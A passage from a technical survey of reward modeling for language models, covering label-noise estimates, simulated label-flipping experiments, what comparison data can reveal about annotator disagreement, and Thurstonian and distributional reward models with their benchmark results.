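| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The last two figures are hard to believe as rates of random error. Flipping half the labels at random would make them no better than coin tosses, and 47.8% is close to half. Pan and colleagues treat reward modeling as predicting a label for each response on its own. A mediocre response can win because the other response was worse, so a model that doesn't compare the two may flag a correct choice as an error. Their count of 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF is about twice the number of comparisons in its training set, which suggests that they split the pairs.

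Estimates of label error also vary widely by method. Cleanlab flagged 6.1% of UltraFeedback, but *PLC-DPO* reports that a separate reward model disagreed with 22.9% of labels in a held-out part of the dataset. Both figures measure how often labels conflict with a model's predictions, so they could count an annotator's unusual tastes as errors and miss mistakes that most annotators share.

### Experiments with wrong labels

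Researchers can avoid this problem by starting with labels they treat as correct and adding errors themselves. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) did this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a gold reward model in place of annotators. They trained smaller reward models on 46,000 comparisons, with either none or 25% of the labels flipped at random. They chose 25% because human annotators often disagree about that much.

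They also trained groups of five reward models on the same labels but with different random seeds. Optimizing the average of the five scores with best-of-n avoided over-optimization when the labels were clean but not when 25% of them were flipped. This is some evidence that random errors make over-optimization worse. More cautious rules, such as using the lowest of the five scores, avoided it in both cases. Compared with using a single model, combining the models improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

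Over-optimization was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which also limited real improvement.

Gao and colleagues showed, using error-free labels, that wrong labels aren't the only cause of over-fitting. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on a gold model's labels and checked them on the policy's later responses. The reward models agreed with the gold model on 76% of comparisons when the responses resembled the training data, but on 58% when the responses didn't. Cleaner labels wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the difficulty comes from unfamiliar responses.

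*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) reports the largest of these experiments, with more than 12,000 setups covering six language models, two datasets, several amounts of data and six levels of annotation quality. A gold reward model again replaced the annotators, but its errors were more realistic than uniform flips. If the true scores of two responses differed by Δ, the simulated annotator chose the better one with probability σ(kΔ), so most mistakes occurred on close pairs. Raising k from 0.5 to 10 lowered the error rate from 38% to 5%.

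Sun and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry with simpler classifiers that predict from a single response whether it won its comparison. The classifiers' log-odds serve as the reward. The researchers tested each reward using best-of-n with 500 responses. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong, and the classifiers did better at higher error rates. With label quality held fixed, the classifiers also did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

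This suggests that a less exact model can be a good choice when labels are noisy. But the reward models in these experiments were small networks or decision trees that used fixed representations of the text. They couldn't adapt the whole language model to individual labels, so the results may not carry over to larger reward models that can.

The error rate in this design also depends on the responses. When their scores vary more, fewer pairs are close, so the same annotators make fewer mistakes. Sun and colleagues found that comparing responses to different prompts improved the reward models for this reason, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar. A gold model can easily compare a poem with an answer about taxes, but it isn't clear that people could do so reliably.

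Noise doesn't always make results worse. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) flipped 10% to 50% of the labels that recorded which of two preferences was stronger. One version of its method became slightly more accurate, which the paper attributes to a regularizing effect.

### Random errors and differences in taste

These experiments add random errors to labels from a single score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) also flips labels uniformly, and says this represents annotations that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". But subjective disagreement has a different effect from random errors when each annotator judges many pairs.

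Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones. If 1,000 people each judge one pair, the share of votes for short answers will almost certainly be close to 60%. If ten people each judge 100 pairs, there is a 17% chance that at least six of them prefer long answers. The reward model would then learn to score long answers higher, despite having 1,000 labels. It would look accurate on new pairs judged by the same ten people, so the developers would need to test it on held-out annotators, as Verhoeven and colleagues did. If all ten people preferred short answers but each choice had an independent 40% chance of being flipped, long answers would almost never get a majority of the 1,000 labels.

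Averaging several judgments has a similar limit. In Afrin and Shihab (2026), *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, the judges are AI models, but the relevant formula applies to people too. If J judges have errors with the same variance v and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

v × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

Three judges cut the variance to a third if their errors are independent, but only to two-thirds if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, no number of judges can reduce it below half. Afrin and Shihab also prove that disagreement between judges doesn't reveal the errors they share. If nearly all annotators overrate confident writing, for example, a soft label will be close to certain and still be wrong about quality.

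Treating differences in taste as random errors can also erase a minority's preferences. If 60% of labels favor A and the developers assume that 20% of labels are flipped, robust DPO estimates that 67% of annotators prefer A. If they assume 40%, the estimate rises to 100%. These corrections are right only if the discounted votes for B were mistakes rather than real preferences.

None of these experiments varies annotator heterogeneity alone. Sun and colleagues come closest by varying k, which sets how consistently simulated annotators follow the gold score, but every annotator in a run has the same k. To test scale heterogeneity directly, researchers could give annotators different values of k while keeping the overall error rate fixed. To test taste heterogeneity, they could keep each pair's overall split at 60-40 and compare annotators who have steady, opposing tastes with annotators who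 all vary at random. They would also need to vary how many pairs each person judges, because with one judgment per person the two kinds of data would look the same.

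## What comparison data can reveal about disagreement

Suppose developers ask many annotators to choose between the same two responses, A and B, and half choose A. There are at least three possible explanations:

- Everyone is unsure. Each annotator prefers A on some occasions and B on others.
- Half the annotators are certain that A is better, and the other half are certain that B is.
- Nobody has a preference, but the form requires a choice, so people click at random.

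Developers might want to average out the uncertainty in the first case, serve the two groups differently in the second, and collect another kind of feedback in the third. But if each annotator answers once and nobody records who gave which answer, the data looks the same in all three cases. Adding annotators would only measure the 50-50 split more precisely. Statisticians would say that single anonymous choices don't identify the cause of the split, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind wouldn't determine it.

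### Three quantities behind a split vote

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out what different kinds of data can reveal about one pair of responses. They assume that each annotator has a stable type, which could reflect their values or how they read the instructions. Each time an annotator sees the pair, they prefer A, prefer B or have no preference, with probabilities that depend on their type. If the form forces a choice, an annotator with no preference is equally likely to pick A or B.

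For each annotator, let m be the probability of preferring A minus the probability of preferring B, and let a be the probability of having no preference. Three quantities then describe the whole group:

- μ is the average of m, or how far the group leans toward A.
- τ is the variance of m between annotators, or how much lasting disagreement there is.
- α is the average of a, or how often annotators have no preference.

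| Explanation of a 50-50 split | μ | τ | α | Changes answer when forced to choose twice | Picks "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is unsure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Two certain camps | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

With single forced choices, the share who choose A is (1 + μ)/2, so the data identifies μ but not τ or α. It does put limits on them. An annotator who has no preference with probability a can't have an m larger than 1 − a in either direction. Since m is between −1 and 1, m² can't exceed 1 − a either. Averaging over annotators gives

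α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

Saravanan and colleagues prove that every combination within these limits is possible. For a 50-50 split, τ and α can take any values that add up to 1 or less. A clear majority doesn't narrow the range much. If 70% choose A, μ is 0.4, so up to 60% of judgments could involve no preference, or τ could be as high as 0.84.

Annotators with no preference may not pick each response equally often, as the fair-coin assumption requires. If 40% of annotators have no preference and always click the first response, it gets 70% of the votes even though the other annotators are evenly divided. If developers don't know how people break ties, they can't even identify μ from the data. Randomizing the order would remove this bias, but not a habit of picking the longer response when in doubt.

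### Asking the same person twice

Lasting disagreement becomes visible if some annotators judge the same pair twice. Record a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. The probability that two choices differ is then half of 1 minus their average product. For two different annotators, the average product is μ². For one annotator who answers twice, it is the average of m², which equals μ² + τ. So

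disagreement between annotators = (1 − μ²)/2

disagreement of annotators with themselves = (1 − μ² − τ)/2

and the first minus the second is τ/2. If two different annotators disagree 50% of the time and annotators contradict themselves 20% of the time, the difference is 0.3 and τ is 0.6.

At least two different populations could produce the same 50% and 20%, so these figures don't mean that 60% of annotators belong to opposing camps. In the first, there are two equal camps whose members pick their favorite response 89% of the time. In the second, 60% of annotators are certain, half of them for each response, and the other 40% choose at random. Repeated answers also can't distinguish whether the people choosing at random are unsure or have no preference, so α could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4. A third answer from each person wouldn't separate the two populations, because 70% of people would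 give the same answer three times in both. A fourth would separate them slightly, because 62% of people would give the same answer every time in the first population and 65% in the second.

The calculation assumes that an annotator's two answers are independent, given their type, but memory would break this assumption. Suppose everyone is unsure, so τ is really 0 and, without memory, people would contradict themselves half the time. If they remember and repeat their first answer 60% of the time, they contradict themselves only 20% of the time, and the estimate of τ is 0.6. Memory alone could therefore produce the numbers in the example.

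Waiting longer between the two questions should help, but the delay also affects what counts as lasting. The advisor in Regenwetter and colleagues' example, whose ranking changes from day to day, would look perfectly consistent if asked twice within an hour, but not if asked on different days. The published rates of self-inconsistency can't be used in the formula because they mostly count changes in ratings, not reversed choices.

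Repeats are also expensive, because roughly 250 people would have to judge the same pair twice to estimate a τ of 0.6 to within about 0.1. However, developers can average the formula over many pairs. If two people judged each of several hundred pairs, and one of them judged it again later, the results would show how much of the dataset's disagreement is lasting, though not which pairs it comes from. MultiPref and similar datasets already have several annotators per pair, so developers would only need to collect the repeats.

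### Allowing "no preference"

A "no preference" button identifies α directly, and μ is the share who choose A minus the share who choose B. But the button doesn't identify τ. If 30% choose A, 30% choose B and 40% have no preference, τ could be anything from 0 to 0.6.

Repeats and the button together identify all three quantities. If τ were 0.6 in this example, its upper limit, then 30% of annotators would always prefer A, 30% would always prefer B and 40% would never have a preference.

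Saravanan and colleagues simulated a developer who has to decide whether to average out disagreement, personalize or ask for more feedback. With only ordinary choices, the developer did little better than guessing. Adding repeats let the developer tell when to personalize, but not whether to average or ask for more feedback. Adding the button instead let them tell when to ask for more feedback, but not when to personalize. They could decide reliably only with both. The simulated annotators followed the theorem's assumptions exactly, so this confirms the mathematics but not that real annotators behave this way.

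If annotators have only one "tie" button, they may press it because they think two responses are equally good or because they can't compare a kind response with an accurate one. Separate buttons would distinguish these cases, although annotators might use either one to avoid a difficult judgment.

Developers also need a training method that can use the answers. *TODO* (2024) points out that the standard DPO loss can't handle ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) solves this with the Davidson model, an extension of Bradley-Terry that gives ties their own probability.

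Identifying lasting disagreement doesn't settle what to do about it, because a high τ could come from annotators holding different values or from two groups of annotators consistently reading the guidelines differently.

### Linking different choices by one person

Developers who want a single policy for everyone may also need to know how strongly people feel. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, aim for the policy with the highest average reward across types of user. In one of their examples, three equally large groups score summaries by length:

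| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

If each group follows its own Bradley-Terry model, the medium summary beats each of the others 50.3% of the time. DPO therefore ranks it first, although it has the lowest average score.

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous choices, even with unlimited data. Opposite rankings can produce the same 50-50 split. Suppose a quarter of annotators score A 5 points above B, while the rest score B 0.68 points above A. A wins half the comparisons and leads by 0.74 points on average. If the scores for A and B are swapped, the split is still 50-50, but B has the higher average.

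They also prove that standard estimation methods can't learn from anonymous choices how much the gap between two rewards varies from person to person. Their remedy is to record when two choices came from the same annotator. These can be choices about different prompts. A model learns to predict how often someone who makes one choice also makes the other, and the researchers then use it to predict what would happen if a person judged one pair twice. Let J₁ be the predicted probability of choosing A both times, and J₂ the probability of choosing A and then B. The overall probability of choosing A is J₁ + J₂, and

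J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²

is the variance between people in the probability of choosing A. With forced choices, this is a quarter of τ. Dividing it by the squared slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at the average reward gap gives an approximate variance V for the gap itself. Where DPO predicts a win rate of σ(h) from a reward gap of h, the corrected version predicts

σ(h) + ½ σ″(h) V

where σ″ is the curve's second derivative. In a small simulation, DPO favored compromise responses, while the corrected version favored the responses with the highest average reward.

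Nobody has to answer the same question twice, so memory of earlier answers is less of a problem. But the model has to estimate how a person would answer a repeated question from their answers to different ones, which is difficult with few answers per person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) mentions a collection of 240,000 votes on chatbots from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

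The correction is also only approximate. In the 50-50 example, swapping A and B doesn't change the variance, so two answers per person to that question still wouldn't be enough to tell which response has the higher average. Three would be enough, because 27% of people would choose A all three times in the original population, but 22% would after the swap.

Shirali and colleagues also consider what developers could do if they knew every annotator's type and got a label from each type for every pair. The odds that a unanimous vote favors one response over the other are the product of each type's odds. The log-odds are therefore the sum of the types' reward gaps, which is the average gap times the number of types. Between the long and medium summaries, the gaps are 3, −1 and −1. They add up to 1, so unanimous votes favor the long summary, which has the higher average reward, by 2.7 to 1.

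Only 9% of votes between these two summaries would be unanimous, and the method discards the rest. The researchers prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly must discard disagreements to find the right answer reliably. This doesn't justify the common practice of filtering out contested pairs, because the method works only when each type has exactly one vote. Three annotators picked at random would agree on the medium summary slightly more often than on the long one. The researchers suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which uses all the data but requires more resources.

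In a test on HH-RLHF with simulated groups that preferred long, short or medium-length text, the unanimous-vote method raised reward models' agreement with the true average ranking from 89.6% to 93.9%, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the simulation redrew the three groups' labels for each pair until all three agreed. For the long and medium summaries, this would take about 32 labels on average, and real annotators would remember their earlier answers.

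### Choosing from three responses

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that the problem with pairs can extend to a whole dataset. They assume that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, such as length and politeness, and that the weights differ between people. If half the annotators have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, every pair of responses splits 50-50, whatever the weights are. If each person makes only one choice, the two groups' choices look the same as random clicking.

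A choice from three responses can reveal the difference. Suppose short, medium and long answers have lengths of −1, 0 and 1, and each annotator gives length a weight of either 2 or −2. Half the annotators have each weight:

| Annotators | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposing groups | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Everyone chooses at random | 33% | 33% | 33% |

In the first population, the medium answer would win half its comparisons against either of the others, but it is rarely anyone's favorite. Developers would miss this if they collected only pairwise comparisons.

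More generally, Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 theorem by Fox and colleagues, from econometrics, to show that one choice per person can identify the full distribution of weights. This requires unlimited annotators and several conditions:

- Annotators choose from at least three responses, and their choices follow the multi-option version of Bradley-Terry.
- Each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features.
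- The features vary freely in every direction around zero.
- Extreme weights aren't too common. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify.
- The prompts and responses that people see don't depend on their tastes.

Some of these conditions are hard to meet with text. The relevant features are usually not known in advance, so the reward model has to learn them, and features such as length and detail tend to be correlated. The last condition can fail when people write their own prompts, as they did for PRISM.

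*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) concludes that pairwise comparisons can't identify which responses' utilities tend to rise and fall together, but choices of the best of three can. With Gaussian rewards, pairwise comparisons can also fail to distinguish a small lead with little noise from a large lead with more noise.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on simulated annotators with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each annotator made one choice between phrases such as "act wild and crazy". They then trained a set of models on these choices with an algorithm that fits hidden annotator types. With three-way choices, the best model's accuracy was 58% for each of the two opposite groups, compared with 52% and 55% with pairs. For the third group, it fell from 65% with pairs to 63%. When the true groups were known during training, accuracy was 71%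 to 77%. The gains are modest, and some may come from extra information, since a three-way choice places the winner above two other responses instead of one.

A person's pairwise comparisons can also identify the weight they give each feature, if the comparisons are numerous and varied enough. The proof requires at least as many comparisons as there are features, and it assumes that the probability of each choice is known. A single choice shows which option won but not how probable that choice was, so in practice each person would need to make many more comparisons.

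Three-way choices introduce context effects that pairwise choices avoid. If annotators favor the middle option because it looks like a compromise, the medium answer will gain votes and the opposing groups will be harder to detect. The theorem rules this out by assuming that each person's score for an option doesn't depend on the other options.

### Choosing a data design

| Design | What it can identify | What it leaves open | Main cost |
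|---|---|---|---|
| One anonymous choice between two | The overall split, if people break ties fairly | Why people disagree | The cheapest option |
| Annotator identifiers | Roughly how much reward gaps vary, or one person's weights after many choices | Tastes of people who make few choices | Privacy protection, and keeping annotators for longer |
| The same pair twice | Lasting disagreement | How many people have no preference | A second judgment with no new pair, and bias from memory |
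| A "no preference" option | How many people have no preference | Whether the remaining disagreement lasts | Fewer clear winners, and a loss that can use ties |
| Best of three | The distribution of tastes, under the conditions above | Whether context affected the choice | More reading, and possible context effects |

Recording which annotator made each choice seems like the best place to start, because it requires no extra judgments and doesn't change the question annotators answer. It also lets developers test a reward model on new annotators. Having annotators judge a small sample of pairs again could then show whether their disagreement is stable enough to be worth modeling. The Community Alignment dataset already links each choice among four responses to the annotator who made it, so researchers could look for opposing tastes in it without collecting new data.

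The evidence for these designs comes from theorems and simulations, not field trials. A fair trial would give each design the same amount of annotator time, since reading a third response or judging a pair again leaves less time for new comparisons. It would also test the resulting models on people who hadn't supplied training labels.

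## Thurstonian reward models

Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's Case V both assume that the noise around each response's score has the same spread. Thurstone's general law gives each response its own spread, so a reward model could represent how much people disagree about a response as well as how good it is on average. Several recent reward models use this idea. Their success depends on whether preference data can determine the spreads and, if so, what the spreads mean.

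### Unequal spreads and correlations

Suppose annotators' utilities for response A follow a normal distribution with mean μ_A and standard deviation σ_A, and likewise for B, and that the two utilities have a correlation of ρ. The difference between them is also normal, so

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B))

If the means are 1 for A and 0 for B, the formula gives these results:

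| Standard deviation of A | Standard deviation of B | Correlation | A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 76% |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 62% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 94% |

More spread in the scores people give the two responses brings the preference probability closer to 50%. A positive correlation between the scores moves it further from 50%, because people who like one response tend to like the other, and what the two scores have in common cancels out in the comparison.

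Unequal spreads can fix some of the errors that come from using a single score. In the earlier example, 60% of annotators ranked three responses A-B-C and 40% ranked them B-C-A. Bradley-Terry put B first and predicted that A would beat B only 42% of the time. A Thurstonian model can instead give A a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1, and give B and C means of 0 and −0.01 with standard deviations of 0.001. A then beats each of the others about 60% of the time, and B practically always beats C, just as in the population. A has the highest mean, and its large spread reflects the 40% of annotators who ranked it last.

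Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, Bradley-Terry ranks responses by their average utility if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every response. Bradley-Terry can get the order wrong when annotators disagree more about some responses than others.

A Gaussian model doesn't always recover average utility either. The mean of a Gaussian distribution is also its median, so the model gives A a higher mean than B whenever it predicts that most people prefer A, however strongly the minority prefers B.

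### Several judgments by one person

Psychologists extended Thurstone's law to people who each judge many pairs. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, reviews this work. In a version that Takane published in 1989, person s has one utility T for each option and uses it in every comparison, but each comparison also has its own error. The person chooses option i over option j if

T_si − T_sj + e_sij > 0

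Someone with a high utility for i will tend to choose it in every pair that includes it, so one person's choices are correlated. These correlations help separate differences in taste from errors that affect only one comparison.

In Cattelan's main example, 303 students in Vienna compared six European universities where they could spend a semester. Case V fits the win rates well, with all 15 predictions within 3.5 percentage points. For example, it predicts that 66% of students would choose London over Paris, which matches the data if a "no preference" answer counts as half a vote for each.

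But the students' tastes differed in ways that the win rates don't show. In a model like Takane's, the estimated correlation between utilities was 0.72 for Barcelona and Milan, and −0.50 for Paris and St. Gallen. Errors specific to one comparison accounted for only about 9% of the variance when students compared Barcelona with London, and about 25% when they compared Barcelona with Milan. A model can therefore predict win rates accurately while missing large differences in taste.

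The choices identify only the variances of the differences between options, up to a common scale, and not the correlations themselves. When Cattelan refitted the model with the Paris–St. Gallen correlation set to −0.69, it fit exactly as well, but the correlation between Barcelona and London changed from 0.06 to −0.06.

The same problem affects the spreads. In another of Cattelan's examples, three uncorrelated options with variances of 1 produce the same choices as three correlated options with variances of 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25. So choices can't show that one response is more divisive than another without an assumption about correlations. The Gaussian reward models described below assume the correlations are zero.

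Tsai and Böckenholt also modeled intransitive choice, and in 2008 they combined their 2006 model with Takane's. The combined model adds a term for how option i looks to a person next to option j. For example, Barcelona might seem more attractive beside Stockholm than beside Milan. One person's choices can then form a cycle even if their underlying utilities don't.

These models are hard to apply to language models. They work best when everyone judges every pair from a small, fixed set. Cattelan considers it unlikely that everyone will judge every pair when there are more than ten options. Preference data has new responses for every prompt, so a reward model has to predict means and spreads from the text.

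### What a normal model can't fit

The logistic and normal curves are nearly interchangeable for pairwise comparisons. With the best rescaling of the scores, they never differ by more than one percentage point. Even if the true scores were known, the largest gap would reach twice its standard error only after about 9,000 judgments of one pair.

In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) note that researchers usually prefer the logistic curve because its heavier tails fit real data better and it is easier to compute. They also show how to use unequal spreads and correlations with a logistic curve. Any large benefit of Thurstonian models must therefore come from the unequal spreads and correlations.

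Even with both, a jointly normal model can't produce a majority cycle. The denominator in Thurstone's law is always positive, so A beats B more than half the time exactly when μ_A is greater than μ_B. Like single scores, the means therefore can't represent a cycle, and the model always satisfies weak stochastic transitivity. The models of Takane and of Tsai and Böckenholt allow individuals to have cycles, but the same proof rules out majority cycles because the models' extra terms average zero across people.

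The general law also has a stricter limit. The standard deviation of the difference between A and C can't exceed the sum of the standard deviations of the A-B and B-C differences. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must therefore beat C at least as often as the lower of those two win rates. Cattelan calls this moderate stochastic transitivity. Bradley-Terry and Case V satisfy a stronger version, in which A must beat C at least as often as the higher of the two rates.

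Condorcet's three groups, whose majorities form a cycle, show how much each assumption costs. The table gives the best fit that each model can approach:

| Model | A beats B | B beats C | C beats A | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual population | 67% | 67% | 67% | 0.637 |
| Bradley-Terry | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.693 |
| Thurstone's general law | 67% | 50% | 50% | 0.674 |
| General law with extra noise for each pair | 67% | 67% | 50% | 0.655 |

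The general law can match one pair by giving the third response a very large spread. With extra noise for each pair, it can match two. Neither model can match all three, and which pairs each one matches is arbitrary.

This limit matters only if majority cycles are common and large, and we can't tell from existing datasets of human judgments whether they are. Unequal spreads remove almost all of Bradley-Terry's error on the 60/40 population, which has no cycle. So a Thurstonian model could still be a substantial improvement if annotators often disagree but rarely produce majority cycles.

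### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues brought this idea to language models in 2023 with distributional preference learning. In one version, the network predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. The loss for a comparison is

−log Φ((μ(chosen) − μ(rejected)) / √(σ(chosen)² + σ(rejected)²))

Another version assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced utilities. The probability that A wins is the chance that a draw from A's distribution is higher than a draw from B's, with ties counting as half.

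The utilities in this categorical version aren't normally distributed, so it can produce a majority cycle. Suppose A's utility is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, B's to be 1, 6 or 8, and C's to be 3, 5 or 7. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. But if the developers then reward the policy with each distribution's mean, A, B and C each get a single score again, which here is 5 for all three.

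The method is meant to detect hidden context, the researchers' term for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. They first tested it on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Each option's utility equaled its number, except that options from 0.8 upward were equally likely to have twice that utility or none. Option 0.9 therefore has a higher average utility than option 0.5 but a lower average win rate, 50% compared with 60%. Standard training ranked the options by win rate, while the new method correctly gave the options above 0.8 a large spread.

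They then used HH-RLHF, with its mix of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. The prompts largely revealed which instruction applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. They measured the share of the variation in utility that came from differences between responses' means:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average σ²)

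With the Gaussian version, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. The categorical version showed the same pattern, at 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The method therefore detected a conflict that the researchers had deliberately made strong.

They also tested whether the spreads could make a reward model safer, using 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response.

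| Reward and training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Gaussian mean, combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Gaussian 1st percentile, combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical mean, combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical 1st percentile, combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

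The improvement came from ranking responses by a low percentile of their learned score distributions, which for the Gaussian version is μ − 2.33σ. This penalizes responses that are helpful by one standard and harmful by the other. Learning a spread didn't help by itself, since ranking responses by their means did worse than the standard method. The Gaussian version beat the standard method by only nine pairs out of 187, so the evidence is stronger for the categorical version.

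A low percentile isn't always a good choice, though. In the college admissions example, the rewards for information about Pell Grants would have a large spread because it matters so much to a minority, so using a low percentile would penalize that information even more.

It is also unclear how well learned spreads reflect ordinary disagreement. In the audit of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, models that predicted a spread identified contested pairs only modestly better than guessing.

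Assuming zero correlation also causes problems when comparing similar responses. Suppose two responses take the same controversial position, so each one's utility has a standard deviation of 3, but one has a typo that lowers its mean utility by 0.5. If the utilities are independent, the clean version wins only 55% of the time. If they have a correlation of 0.99, which is more realistic for near-copies, it wins 88% of the time. A model that assumes independence can match the higher rate only by shrinking the standard deviations or exaggerating the effect of the typo.

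### Adding anchors

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that Gaussian reward models have done no better than Bradley-Terry because comparisons don't identify the mean and spread. They prove that adding the same amount to every mean, or multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

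Neither change affects which response has the highest mean or the highest 1st percentile, so this result can't explain poor rankings. But the problem is worse when each prompt has only two responses. A lead of 1 in mean utility with standard deviations of 1 and 1 gives a 76% win rate, and so does a lead of 2.24 with standard deviations of 3 and 1, or 1 and 3, so the win rate doesn't show which response people disagree about more. For one prompt, even independent Gaussian utilities need at least four responses before there are as many win rates as unknown quantities. With fewer, the network has to rely on patterns from other prompts to estimate the rest.

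Fang and colleagues' solution is to ask whether each response is above two fixed quality thresholds, or anchors, τ₁ and τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values for which Φ(z) equals the probability of being above each threshold. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁

where r is the mean and s is the standard deviation. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of judgments put a response above −1 and 50% put it above 1, then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2. If 98% put it above −1, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 1.

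On artificial data, the anchors let the model recover the true means and spreads. It still did better than the plain Gaussian model when up to 40% of the anchor labels were wrong.

The theorem assumes that anchor labels come from the same varying utilities as the choices, but the text datasets had no such labels. The text experiments instead used scores from Skywork, an outside reward model, or from one of two DeepSeek models acting as judges, with the thresholds set at the 25th and 75th percentiles of these scores. Each response therefore got one fixed label, which contains no information about how much people disagree. The spread that the model learns from these labels may partly measure how hard it is to predict Skywork's or DeepSeek's score.

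The researchers trained reward models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, a dataset in which ten reward models play the annotators. They dropped pairs with evenly split votes, so some of the most contested comparisons are missing. They tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is meant to be better. The table shows some of the accuracies, with the best of the three anchored versions in the last column:

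| Training data and model size | Bradley-Terry, vote shares | Bradley-Terry, majority votes | Plain Gaussian | Best anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1 billion parameters | 44.7% | 58.6% | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| MultiPref, 3 billion | 71.7% | 75.9% | 73.2% | 82.1% |
| MultiPref, 8 billion | 72.6% | 69.0% | 78.3% | 83.1% |
| HelpSteer3, 1 billion | 69.1% | 64.8% | 65.7% | 71.6% |
| HelpSteer3, 3 billion | 79.4% | 77.7% | 78.7% | 83.8% |
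| HelpSteer2, 1 billion | 72.2% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 74.9% |
| HelpSteer2, 8 billion | 87.1% | 85.1% | 88.2% | 88.8% |
| PersonalLLM, 1 billion | 71.3% | 68.6% | 70.6% | 71.7% |

The plain Gaussian model did better than Bradley-Terry with vote shares in four of these eight cases and worse in the other four. Its 5.7-point lead with the largest model on MultiPref suggests that spreads may sometimes help by themselves. The best anchored version came first in all eight cases, with a lead that ranged from less than one point to more than eight.

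Anchors usually improved calibration too, bringing predicted probabilities closer to the outcomes. One measure was the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, where lower is better. For the 3-billion-parameter models trained on MultiPref, it was 0.209 for Bradley-Terry with vote shares, 0.201 for the plain Gaussian model and 0.167 with anchors from the smaller DeepSeek model. Majority labels often made calibration worse, which is expected because they treat a narrow win as certain.

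### Did the spread or the extra labels help?

These experiments don't separate the effect of the Thurstonian form from that of the extra supervision. The anchored models, unlike the Bradley-Terry models, learned from an outside model's judgments of quality. Skywork alone scores 93.1% on RewardBench, higher than any of the trained models. Fang and colleagues report how well the anchor sources do by themselves, but they don't train a Bradley-Terry model with the same anchor labels.

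This control would be easy to run. A Bradley-Terry model could train on both kinds of label by predicting that a response is above threshold τ with probability σ(r − τ). If it matched the anchored Gaussian model, the gain would come from the labels. If it did worse, that would be good evidence that the spread helps.

The results on PPE-P, a benchmark based on human votes, also suggest that the outside labels matter. Among the 8-billion-parameter models trained on MultiPref, the best anchored version scored 61.3%, compared with 60.4% for Bradley-Terry with vote shares. On RewardBench, it led by more than 10 points. If the models mainly learned from the anchors how much people disagree, one would expect a larger gain on human votes.

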